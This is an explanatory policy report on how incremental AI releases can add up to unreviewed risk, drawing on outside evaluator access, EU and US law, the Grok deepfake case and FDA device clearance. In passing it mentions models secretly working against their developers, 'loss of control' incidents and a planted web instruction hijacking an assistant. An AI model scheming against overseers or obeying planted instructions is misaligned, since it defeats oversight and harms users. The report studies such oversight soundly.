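CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had Anthropic laptops or other company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example,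 is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own project, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
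| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of alignment tests done after training |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The projects cover worthwhile subjects, but none examines whether a year of product releases has added up to something unacceptable. Transluce may come closest. Its first project lasts six weeks, and OpenAI has said it intends to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI agreed to.

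Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

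OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is fair for a first attempt. Even without fuller access, an evaluator can discover a dangerous combination of features by testing the product, whether or not anyone intended it. But to discover that someone had planned the combination and kept it from reviewers, the evaluator would probably need to talk to staff freely or read what they wrote to each other.

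Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

#### Looking at a longer period

METR has shown that outsiders can study change over a long period when a company gives them the data. Separately from the new evaluators' work, it examined about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes its finding that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR's researchers did not fully agree on the size of the acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions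 limited how much detail they could publish.

The study measured the speed of progress, so it doesn't show whether that year's releases were acceptable together. But its result affects how often someone needs to check. If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic could keep publishing Risk Reports every six months and still let about twice as much change build up between them.

An assessment can also cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents they used internally. The assessment window was one month. Repeating the assessment with the same questions would show much more clearly how those risks accumulate, and each company's results could serve as a baseline for its next ones.

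METR takes no payment for this work, which helps its independence, but it relies on the companies for access and for free use of their models. The companies also decide whom to invite. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid a serious dispute, even if nobody pressures it.

### A list of what must stay true

A safety case depends on facts about the setting it describes. If the developer lists those facts, the safety case could make changes easier to review, because a team proposing a change can check which ones the change would make false.

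Take the invented assistant again. Suppose that in March, when it learns to read web pages, the developer argues that a stranger's planted instruction can't do serious harm. The argument might depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption in March | Change that would break it |
|---|---|
| The assistant forgets everything when a conversation ends | memory, in June |
| It has no private information from other conversations | memory, in June |
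| It can't act through the user's accounts | email and payments, in September |
| It can fetch pages only from approved addresses | any wider web access |

In June, the team that wants to add memory would find that memory breaks the first two assumptions. The reviewers might still approve it, reasoning that the assistant can't send email or spend money. They would then write in the safety case that memory is acceptable *because* the assistant can't act through the user's accounts.

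In September, the email team would find that sentence and learn that its feature removes the main reason memory was allowed, and that the reviewers need to consider web access, memory and email together. In the original story, the September reviewers had no prompt to look at memory again.

Developers should state some assumptions as numbers. A developer might assume that attackers succeed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, or that only 5,000 approved customers have access. If it writes only that the success rate is "low" or the group is "small", each team can decide that its own change makes no real difference.

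Such a list covers only the assumptions its authors noticed. It can also turn into a series of patches if each team rewrites only the entries its own changes have made false. Somebody therefore has to reread the whole argument periodically and compare it with the level of risk the developer originally agreed to accept.

Anthropic has used parts of this approach. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A model outside that scope would presumably need a new argument. Anthropic also says in its current policy that it will either keep safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or track and report noteworthy departures. But it may report a departure months afterwards, whereas the list is meant to catch departures before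 release.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. The document's guidelines cover training runs, so they don't address tools that OpenAI adds to a finished model. Neither company has clearly committed to keeping a list of assumptions for each product and checking it before every release.

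### Could reviewers recognise a plan?

All the measures described so far would help with drift. Testing the whole product against a fixed limit would also stop a planned sequence. So knowing about the plan matters mainly because reviewers could act earlier, before the developer has published something it can't take back or customers depend on the first few releases.

#### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

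The closest public example concerns privacy. In February 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its smart glasses. The feature, which staff called Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. An internal document from May 2025 described a plan to offer it first to attendees of a conference for the blind, then to the general public. Meta did not go ahead with that first release.

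The newspaper also described an internal memo in favor of launching during a turbulent political period, when the campaign groups most likely to object would be busy with other things. Meta responded that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything. It added that similar products were already on the market.

One innocent explanation for the plan to start with blind users is that they would benefit from this feature more than almost anyone else, because they can't see who has just walked into a room. Starting with them could also make the technology look more sympathetic before everyone else got it. The reported documents don't show which reason mattered more.

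Staged access would have offered less protection here than usual, because the people at risk from face recognition are mainly those in view of the glasses. A small first group limits the number of wearers, but each wearer may meet hundreds of strangers, who have no say in being part of the trial.

The timing memo is more troubling because it suggests that someone at Meta wanted to reduce outside scrutiny of a product they expected people to oppose. But it isn't evidence that anyone divided the product to deceive Meta's own reviewers. The documents named the public launch as the goal, so people who read them could judge the whole plan. Face recognition also isn't the kind of severe capability that AI safety frameworks cover.

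#### Automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks, which until then had been done mostly by people. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. In internal documents seen by NPR, the company considered automating reviews in more sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

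Meta's answer is reasonable for a single update. Over a series of updates, a lot depends on how the system classifies changes as low-risk. If it uses only the answers about the latest change, every small step may qualify for automatic approval, and no human reviewer will see any of them.

Automation could also make a series easier to spot. Software can keep every questionnaire a team has submitted and compare them in seconds, which few human reviewers would have time to do. It could send a product to a person after a set number of automatic approvals, or once the product gained a certain combination of permissions. NPR's report doesn't establish whether Meta's system does anything like this.

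### Does each part make sense alone?

Environmental lawyers have worked on a similar problem for decades. In the United States, federal agencies have to study the environmental effects of major projects before they approve them. An agency might avoid a full study by dividing one large project into several small ones, which lawyers call *segmentation*. To detect it, courts ask whether each part has *independent utility*, meaning that it would be worth doing even if the other parts never happened.

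The US Forest Service planned to build a road in a national forest in Idaho and sell timber from the area the road would open up, but it treated these as separate projects. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled that it had to study the effects of both together, because loggers couldn't get the timber out without the road and nobody would have built the road without the timber.

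Federal highway rules also require that a section of road run between sensible end points and that building it not rule out alternatives for other improvements planners can already foresee. The second condition is useful because a first step can make a later one hard to refuse, even when the first step has a purpose of its own.

Courts may now apply these ideas less strictly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies and said that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. The ruling affects what someone can win in court, but a company's reviewers can still ask whether separate releases add up to a capability they would have refused at once.

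Imagine a developer with this roadmap for a coding agent:

| Planned release | Worth doing if nothing else follows? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent suggests changes to a company's servers | yes |
| 2. Each agent gets a permanent administrator account, which no current feature uses | no |
| 3. The agent changes servers without asking anyone | yes, but it needs release 2 |

The second release makes sense only as preparation for the third, so the reviewers should treat the two as one proposal and decide whether to allow unsupervised changes before they approve the accounts. If they wait, they will hear in the third review that the agent already has the access and that the release only removes a confirmation button.

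Every release of the invented assistant passes the same test, because reading web pages is useful without memory, memory is useful without email, and email is useful without either. The product still ends up dangerous. Reviewers can use the test to find steps that belong to one project, but it doesn't help when separate, sensible projects happen to add up to a dangerous capability.

European environmental law has addressed that case too. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered Irish rules that exempted projects below a certain size from assessment. It found that Ireland had gone too far by ignoring projects' cumulative effect when it set the limits, since many small projects could all escape assessment while together doing significant damage. An AI developer also needs both checks, one for steps that depend on each other and one for the total.

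The independent-purpose test is probably weaker for software than for roads. A road to an empty hillside costs millions, so building one is good evidence of a larger plan. Software features can be cheap to build and most have some plausible use, so someone who has planned a sequence can usually describe a benefit for each step, and may even believe in it.

Reviewers can learn more from the test if they also ask what the team plans to build on the release over the next year, and check the budget and schedule as well as the description. A team that omits its plan from a document may have broken no rule, but if the form asks for the plan directly, omitting it is a false answer, and a colleague who knows about the plan has something definite to report.

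Colleagues may be the best source of information. Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. An employee who has seen the roadmap can compare it with the report. This depends on employees believing it is safe to speak up. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, including one who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. The three then said they worried the company was retreating from its promise about access. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason involved inappropriate sharing of information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

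### What evidence is there of deliberate splitting?

There is no well-documented public case of an AI developer splitting up a dangerous capability to get it past its own safety reviewers. The most similar known releases came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI widened access to their strongest hacking models. They don't fit because both companies had already announced what the models could do, which a developer that expected its reviewers to refuse would have had good reason to hide.

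This is weak evidence that developers don't plan a series of releases to pass review, because the documents that would show such a plan are private. The Meta memo became public only because journalists obtained it. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic since October and inside OpenAI since November, but most of them are checking for misbehaviour by the models, not by the companies' managers.

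Court cases may eventually produce more evidence. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general described 80 incidents of "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. He did not accuse it of splitting releases in that account, but if the case goes far enough, OpenAI may have to hand over the internal messages where any plan to do so would appear.

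## What does the law require when an AI product changes?

The EU comes closest to requiring a new assessment once a model has changed enough overall, however small each step was. California requires a new public report when a developer has "substantially modified" a model, but lets the developer decide what that means. The EU and the UK also have rules for online platforms that add risky features. Nearly all these laws rely on the company to notice that a change matters.

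### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) gives the details. Companies can sign the code as a way to comply with the Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting said they had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

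A company that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment and write a *Model Report* for the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the EU market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A similar list of assumptions would have helped the invented assistant's reviewers.

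The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions described in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or *affordances* (what its set-up lets it do, including the tools it can reach) have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
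- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better tests suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

If the company causes the change on purpose, it must finish a full reassessment and update the report before it offers the changed model.

This is a good rule for a product that changes in steps, because the company has to compare the current model with a written justification, not with last month's version. Ten small updates count if together they have undermined the justification. A new tool can count even if the model hasn't changed.

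The company still has to notice that the justification has failed, and two other rules make this more likely. It must run lighter tests at *trigger points*, which it can define by time, training computation, user access, tools or other criteria, so it can combine a running count with a check on each new tool. It chooses the trigger points itself but must justify them in a framework that the AI Office can read.

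The other rule is a deadline. For its most capable models on the market, a company has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. It doesn't need to send an update if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last one
- it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
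- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified

#### The ten updates again

The model in the earlier example, which improves by 15% a month, passes its threshold in September. After a full assessment on 1 January, the Code's next report would be due around 1 July and the one after that the following January, four months after the model passes the threshold.

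But the Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible improvements after the assessment. In July, the company would know that at the current rate the model would pass the threshold in September. It could hardly call the risk acceptable for the next six months without stronger safeguards or a plan to reassess before September. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, though, so a company that forecasts slower progress could choose one that is too small.

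The company also sets its own limit by defining tiers of risk, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It can later revise the framework that contains them, but it must log the change and give the AI Office the new version.

#### How much of the product does the Code cover?

The Code applies to models, not to finished products, but companies must test a model with tools and surrounding software that match those of any product they plan or are considering for it. If the invented assistant's developer already planned in January to add email in September, it would have to test the model with email in January.

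This makes it harder for a company to deliberately split a capability across releases. The Model Report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company that hides its plans from the people who write the report would risk giving the AI Office false information.

However, the rules cover only systemic risks, which would not normally include the theft of one user's emails, so I am stretching them by applying them to the invented assistant. Outsiders also have few ways to check what companies do, because companies need only publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

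### Can one exemption lead to another?

A full assessment of every minor model would waste effort, so the Code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. For example, the company can skip the six-month update and independent outside testing.

To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. It may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.

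Those minor gains could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. Suppose a company treats a gain of 1 point on a 100-point test as minor, and its fully assessed model scores 60. Without another full assessment, the tenth new model could score 70 if the company can compare each model with the one before, but no more than 61 if it has to compare them all with the original.

The Code seems to require comparison with the original, at least for newer models. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, the company must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it qualified by comparison shouldn't count as a reference model.

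Samwald and colleagues don't state this outright. The best support for it is the rule that, when a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the model that relied on it. That wording implies that the model hadn't completed the full assessment. A company could reply that a process with permitted reductions is still complete. The AI Office could resolve the question with brief guidance.

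The gap is clearer for older models. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can be a reference without ever having had a full assessment under the Code, provided the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 meets the date condition, although Anthropic released it without having settled how dangerous it was.

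This gap should matter less over time. The strongest new models score well above those of early 2025, so their developers can't use the older models as references. The gap could still help a company with a small, cheap model that is about as capable as the company's best model was in early 2025.

The six-month grace period worries me more, because a company that discovers its reference model was dangerous can keep selling a similar model while it looks for a different comparison. The general duty to act on unacceptable risks still applies, but a company that has just lost its main evidence of safety should have to produce new evidence in less than six months.

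### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework the Code requires. It gives further training, riskier integrations into its own systems and serious incidents as reasons to update a Model Report. In several places its wording is looser than the Code's:

| | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | send an updated report | determine whether to update the report |
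| No update needed if | capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | capabilities have not *materially* changed |
| Or if a more capable model | will be on the market in less than a month | is planned for release in less than a month |
| Or if the model is similarly safe or safer | for each systemic risk identified | no mention of each risk |
| Lighter tests | required at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

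The second row matters most for products that grow in steps. Suppose OpenAI gives a model five new tools in six months without further training. Under the Code, these tools change the model's affordances, so OpenAI can't use that exception to avoid an update. Under OpenAI's wording, it could if it thinks the model's capabilities are about the same.

OpenAI's separate rule on integrations would still apply if the tools "materially increase risk", so it should cover a product like dots, which gave an existing model far more access. It is less likely to cover five modest tools if staff consider them one at a time and find that none materially increases risk.

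A public summary doesn't have to reproduce every rule, and the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may follow the Code exactly. OpenAI also promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model might fail. This record would be useful to later reviewers, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the summary to check it before every release.

The framework required by law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A combination of tools that falls outside OpenAI's policy could therefore need an assessment under the legally required framework.

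### What counts as "substantially modified"?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

The law requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", a term the law doesn't define. This could work well if a developer chose a clear rule, such as requiring a new report whenever training has improved the model by a set amount since the last report.

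OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its framework for SB 53, doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". Under the closest passage, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, and then decide whether its report needs an update. This gives little idea of how much change would be enough.

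SB 53 also doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare a new one with. It could be the last version the developer published a report on, or the version released a month earlier. In the example of ten updates, the first comparison would show a fourfold improvement by November and the second only 15%. The first seems closer to the law's purpose, but a developer could use the second without obviously breaking the law.

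The law's wording is even harder to apply to a new tool. A developer that gives a model permission to send email has changed the product but hasn't clearly modified the model. Several tools could therefore combine to create a capability without a new report.

SB 53 covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing the training into stages. Once a model is covered, however, the total doesn't affect when the developer must report again.

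New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it raises much the same question about how much a developer can change a model before having to report again.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor reviewing a year of releases could notice that twelve updates, none of them substantial alone, had produced a very different model. But if auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, one with a vague framework will pass easily. The audits will be most useful if auditors can also object to the developer's definition of a substantial change.

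### When a platform adds a feature

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online services, so it covers their features as well as any model behind them. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess their systemic risks every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The yearly assessment should catch small changes that build up, and the assessment before launch should catch a feature that completes a dangerous combination. But the Act doesn't define a "critical impact", so the platform initially decides whether a feature is likely to have one.

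The main test of this duty is Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. X had 112 million monthly users in the EU when the European Commission designated it a very large platform in 2023, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 2024 | X adds Grok in various ways, including to generate text and images and to give context on posts |
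| Late 2025 | users can ask Grok to alter photos of real people |
| 31 December 2025 | a surge of sexualised images begins |
| 8 January 2026 | X restricts the feature |
| 26 January 2026 | the Commission opens an investigation |

SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes the early functions. The surge began after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Users then had Grok undress women and children in real photos. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing the *New York Times* and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

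#### Was it the combination?

Grok's image editing was more dangerous on X than it would have been in a separate app. X already had photos of real people, an assistant that users could instruct in a few words, and a huge audience. Adding editing let users combine these to make and spread sexual images of strangers, and in that sense the harm came from a joint capability.

But the Grok case is a poor example of reviewers approving a series of harmless steps. A tool that edits photos of real people could obviously be used for sexual abuse, and a competent review of that one feature would have tested for it. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were removed or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, a better method for assessing the combined effect of changes would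 have made little difference, because there were so few people to use it.

#### What X assessed

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and considered the controls on it managed. X's assessments of the risk to minors focused on age checks and minors' access to the platform.

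The yearly assessment can't catch accumulated change if the platform leaves out the part that is changing. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service. She wants the Commission to clarify that platforms can't leave out integrated services as they please.

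The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether X had sent the Commission a special report on functions with a critical impact before launching them. On the same day, it extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

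According to Vergnolle, the Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission's previous case against X started in December 2023 and led to its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. The fine was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. Nobody yet knows how the Commission will interpret "critical impact", and a platform could add dozens of features before that becomes clear.

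### Significant changes in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar duty with a lower threshold. Before a service makes a significant change to its design or operation, it must carry out a further assessment of the risk from illegal content. More features should count as a "significant" change than as having a "critical impact".

It is less clear whether a run of small changes can count as a significant one. The further assessment has to cover the effects of the proposed change, which suggests that services can consider changes one at a time. But they have a general duty to keep their existing assessment up to date. A service that made twenty small changes and never revisited its assessment would probably breach that duty, even if none of the changes required an assessment before launch. The problem might then be found only after the twentieth change had reached users.

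Much therefore depends on how Ofcom, the regulator, applies the two duties. In January 2026 it opened its own investigation into X over Grok, which covers whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Image editing was such a large change that Ofcom could rule against X without deciding how small changes add up.

### A ban on the result

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies can't sell such systems or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

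The ban is the simplest rule to apply to a product that changes in steps. If the finished system falls under the ban, it is illegal however many releases it took to build, so nobody has to decide whether the latest feature was significant or choose a version to compare it with.

Someone still has to test the system and enforce the result for the rule to work. UA.News, citing Politico, reported in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the ones that already applied to Grok.

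Lawmakers would also find such a ban harder to write for most of the severe capabilities in developers' safety frameworks. A sexual image made without consent is harmful whoever asks for it, but a model that finds security flaws helps people who fix them as well as people who exploit them. A limit on such a model therefore has to depend on who has access and which safeguards are in place, and both can change with the next release.

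## How do medical-device and aviation regulators count accumulated change?

For decades, US regulators of medical devices and aircraft have had to decide when a changed product needs a new assessment. Both tell companies to consider small changes together, but each still allowed a dangerous product onto the market. A metal hip implant reached patients through a series of comparisons with earlier implants. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function became much more powerful during development, and the safety analysis didn't fully account for the change.

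### Clearance by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires *premarket approval*, which involves clinical data, for the riskiest medical devices. Most other devices that need review go through the *510(k) route*, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The maker usually doesn't need a clinical study.

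A maker that changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the maker should compare the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, even if it has since sold several later versions. If the changes since that clearance add up to a significant effect, the maker should apply again. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess each one separately and all of them together.

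The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies the same rule to software. Bug fixes, patches and "tweaks" all count as design changes, whatever the maker calls them. Makers also have to consider software and hardware changes together.

Several details would be useful in an AI release review:

- Makers must document the changes they decide not to submit, and FDA investigators can ask for the records. The next application should also describe those changes if they concern anything the first application would have covered.
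- A maker can introduce a minor change while a major one awaits clearance, but only if the minor change works independently of it. This resembles the test that courts use to detect a road project split into parts.
- A change from prescription to over-the-counter sale usually needs a new clearance, even if the device stays the same, because untrained users may need different instructions. For an AI product, this corresponds to opening access from vetted users to everyone.
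- If nobody can estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm, the maker should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

Both documents are recommendations, though the regulation they interpret is binding. They still specify which earlier version a small update should be compared with, which OpenAI's framework leaves partly open. AI developers' early counting triggers also measured from the last assessment, but they counted computation or months, while the FDA asks about the effect on safety.

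Counting changes this way takes makers time and money, and they have resisted it. When the FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011, companies claimed the number of applications would grow exponentially. Congress withdrew the draft by law the following year, according to Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance on Changes Related to Cleared* (2017).

### How the count starts again

The rule counts changes only since the last clearance. Suppose a maker must apply for a new clearance once its changes have added 2 units of risk, and each change adds 0.5. The maker applies at the fourth change. If the FDA finds the device equivalent to the last cleared version, the new version becomes the starting point and the count returns to zero. After five such rounds, the device has 10 more units of risk than the original, although the maker has counted every change correctly.

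The FDA isn't supposed to clear a device that is less safe than its predicate. But a comparison of designs and materials may not reveal that an implant will fail slightly more often in patients, so small losses in safety can build up, as in bio-creep. The first device in the chain may not have been safe either, because many of the devices on sale when the system began in 1976 had never been assessed for safety.

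Researchers call the resulting drift *predicate creep*. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example involving three diagnostic products:

| Cleared | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Remedi HS | tests for illegal drugs |
| 2005 | BioPlex 2200 software | helps diagnose autoimmune disorders |
| 2008 | Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test | identifies where a tumour came from |

Each later product relied on the one above it. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but showing that a drug test works provides very little evidence that a cancer test does.

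*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicate chains of meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors spread over about seven generations, and one had 165. A reviewer of the latest mesh wouldn't normally go back through its whole ancestry, though a long ancestry doesn't make a mesh dangerous. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) suggest an easier check, looking for changes in the FDA's product codes and classifications along the chain.

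*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared 28,556 devices and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Devices that need full approval are usually more dangerous to begin with, so this doesn't mean that the 510(k) route is safer. It does mean that stricter review doesn't guarantee safety, and that most chains of comparisons don't end in disaster.

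### The ASR hip implant

The best-documented failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. A metal ball on the thigh bone turned inside a metal cup in the pelvis. The FDA cleared the American version in stages, and two of the applications show how the sizes grew:

| Clearance | Ball diameter | Cup diameter | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | 39–55 mm | 44–62 mm | three |
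| July 2008 | 57–63 mm | 64–70 mm | seven, including the 2005 version |

The first row comes from DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) and the second from the application in Innolitics' *K080991 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc*. In 2008 DePuy described the change in one sentence: "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes." The company provided no clinical data.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, traced the 2008 hip implant back through 95 other devices over more than five decades. The chain ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients were much more likely to need a second operation than with other hips. The FDA could still accept a chain that ended in them. Even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, unless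 the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it.

The ASR XL combined a porous surface for bone to grow into, metal-on-metal contact and very large balls. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some predicates for the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which the ball moves against the patient's cartilage rather than a metal cup. The closest device with good clinical evidence, the original Metasul hip, had a layer of polyethylene inside its cup and balls no larger than 32 mm.

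This is the same mistake as testing an AI product's features separately. Reviewers had a precedent for each of the hip's features but no evidence about the combination, which a clinical trial of the finished hip might have provided.

In September 2008, two months after the second clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the device unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that August. By then about 93,000 people had received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

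A five-year figure published in 2010 must come from patients who had their operations by about 2005, so it can't show that the ASR's larger sizes of 2008 did the damage. The earlier versions were probably bad already. If so, the 2008 review compared a new device with a faulty one and found them similar. The ASR also benefited from a loophole. Congress had always meant high-risk devices like it to go through premarket approval, but let them use the 510(k) route until the FDA wrote the necessary rules.

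DePuy also made an ASR for *resurfacing*, in which the surgeon caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The FDA treated resurfacing as a new technique and put this version through the stricter route, asking for a clinical study. The FDA never approved it, though surgeons used it in Europe.

In 2016, 40 years after Congress created the system for regulating medical devices, the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip implants. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*, there wasn't enough evidence that lighter controls would keep patients safe.

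The ASR shows why it matters what the "last assessment" measured. The FDA's rule for changes refers back to the last clearance, but a clearance is itself only a comparison with an earlier device. Similarly, a developer that measures each AI update from its last review gains little if that review only compared the product with its predecessor. The EU's rule on reference models for AI could have the same weakness if companies were allowed to use a reference model that had itself been assessed only by comparison with another.

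### Approving changes in advance

AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, may need frequent updates as manufacturers collect more data. Getting a new clearance for each update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

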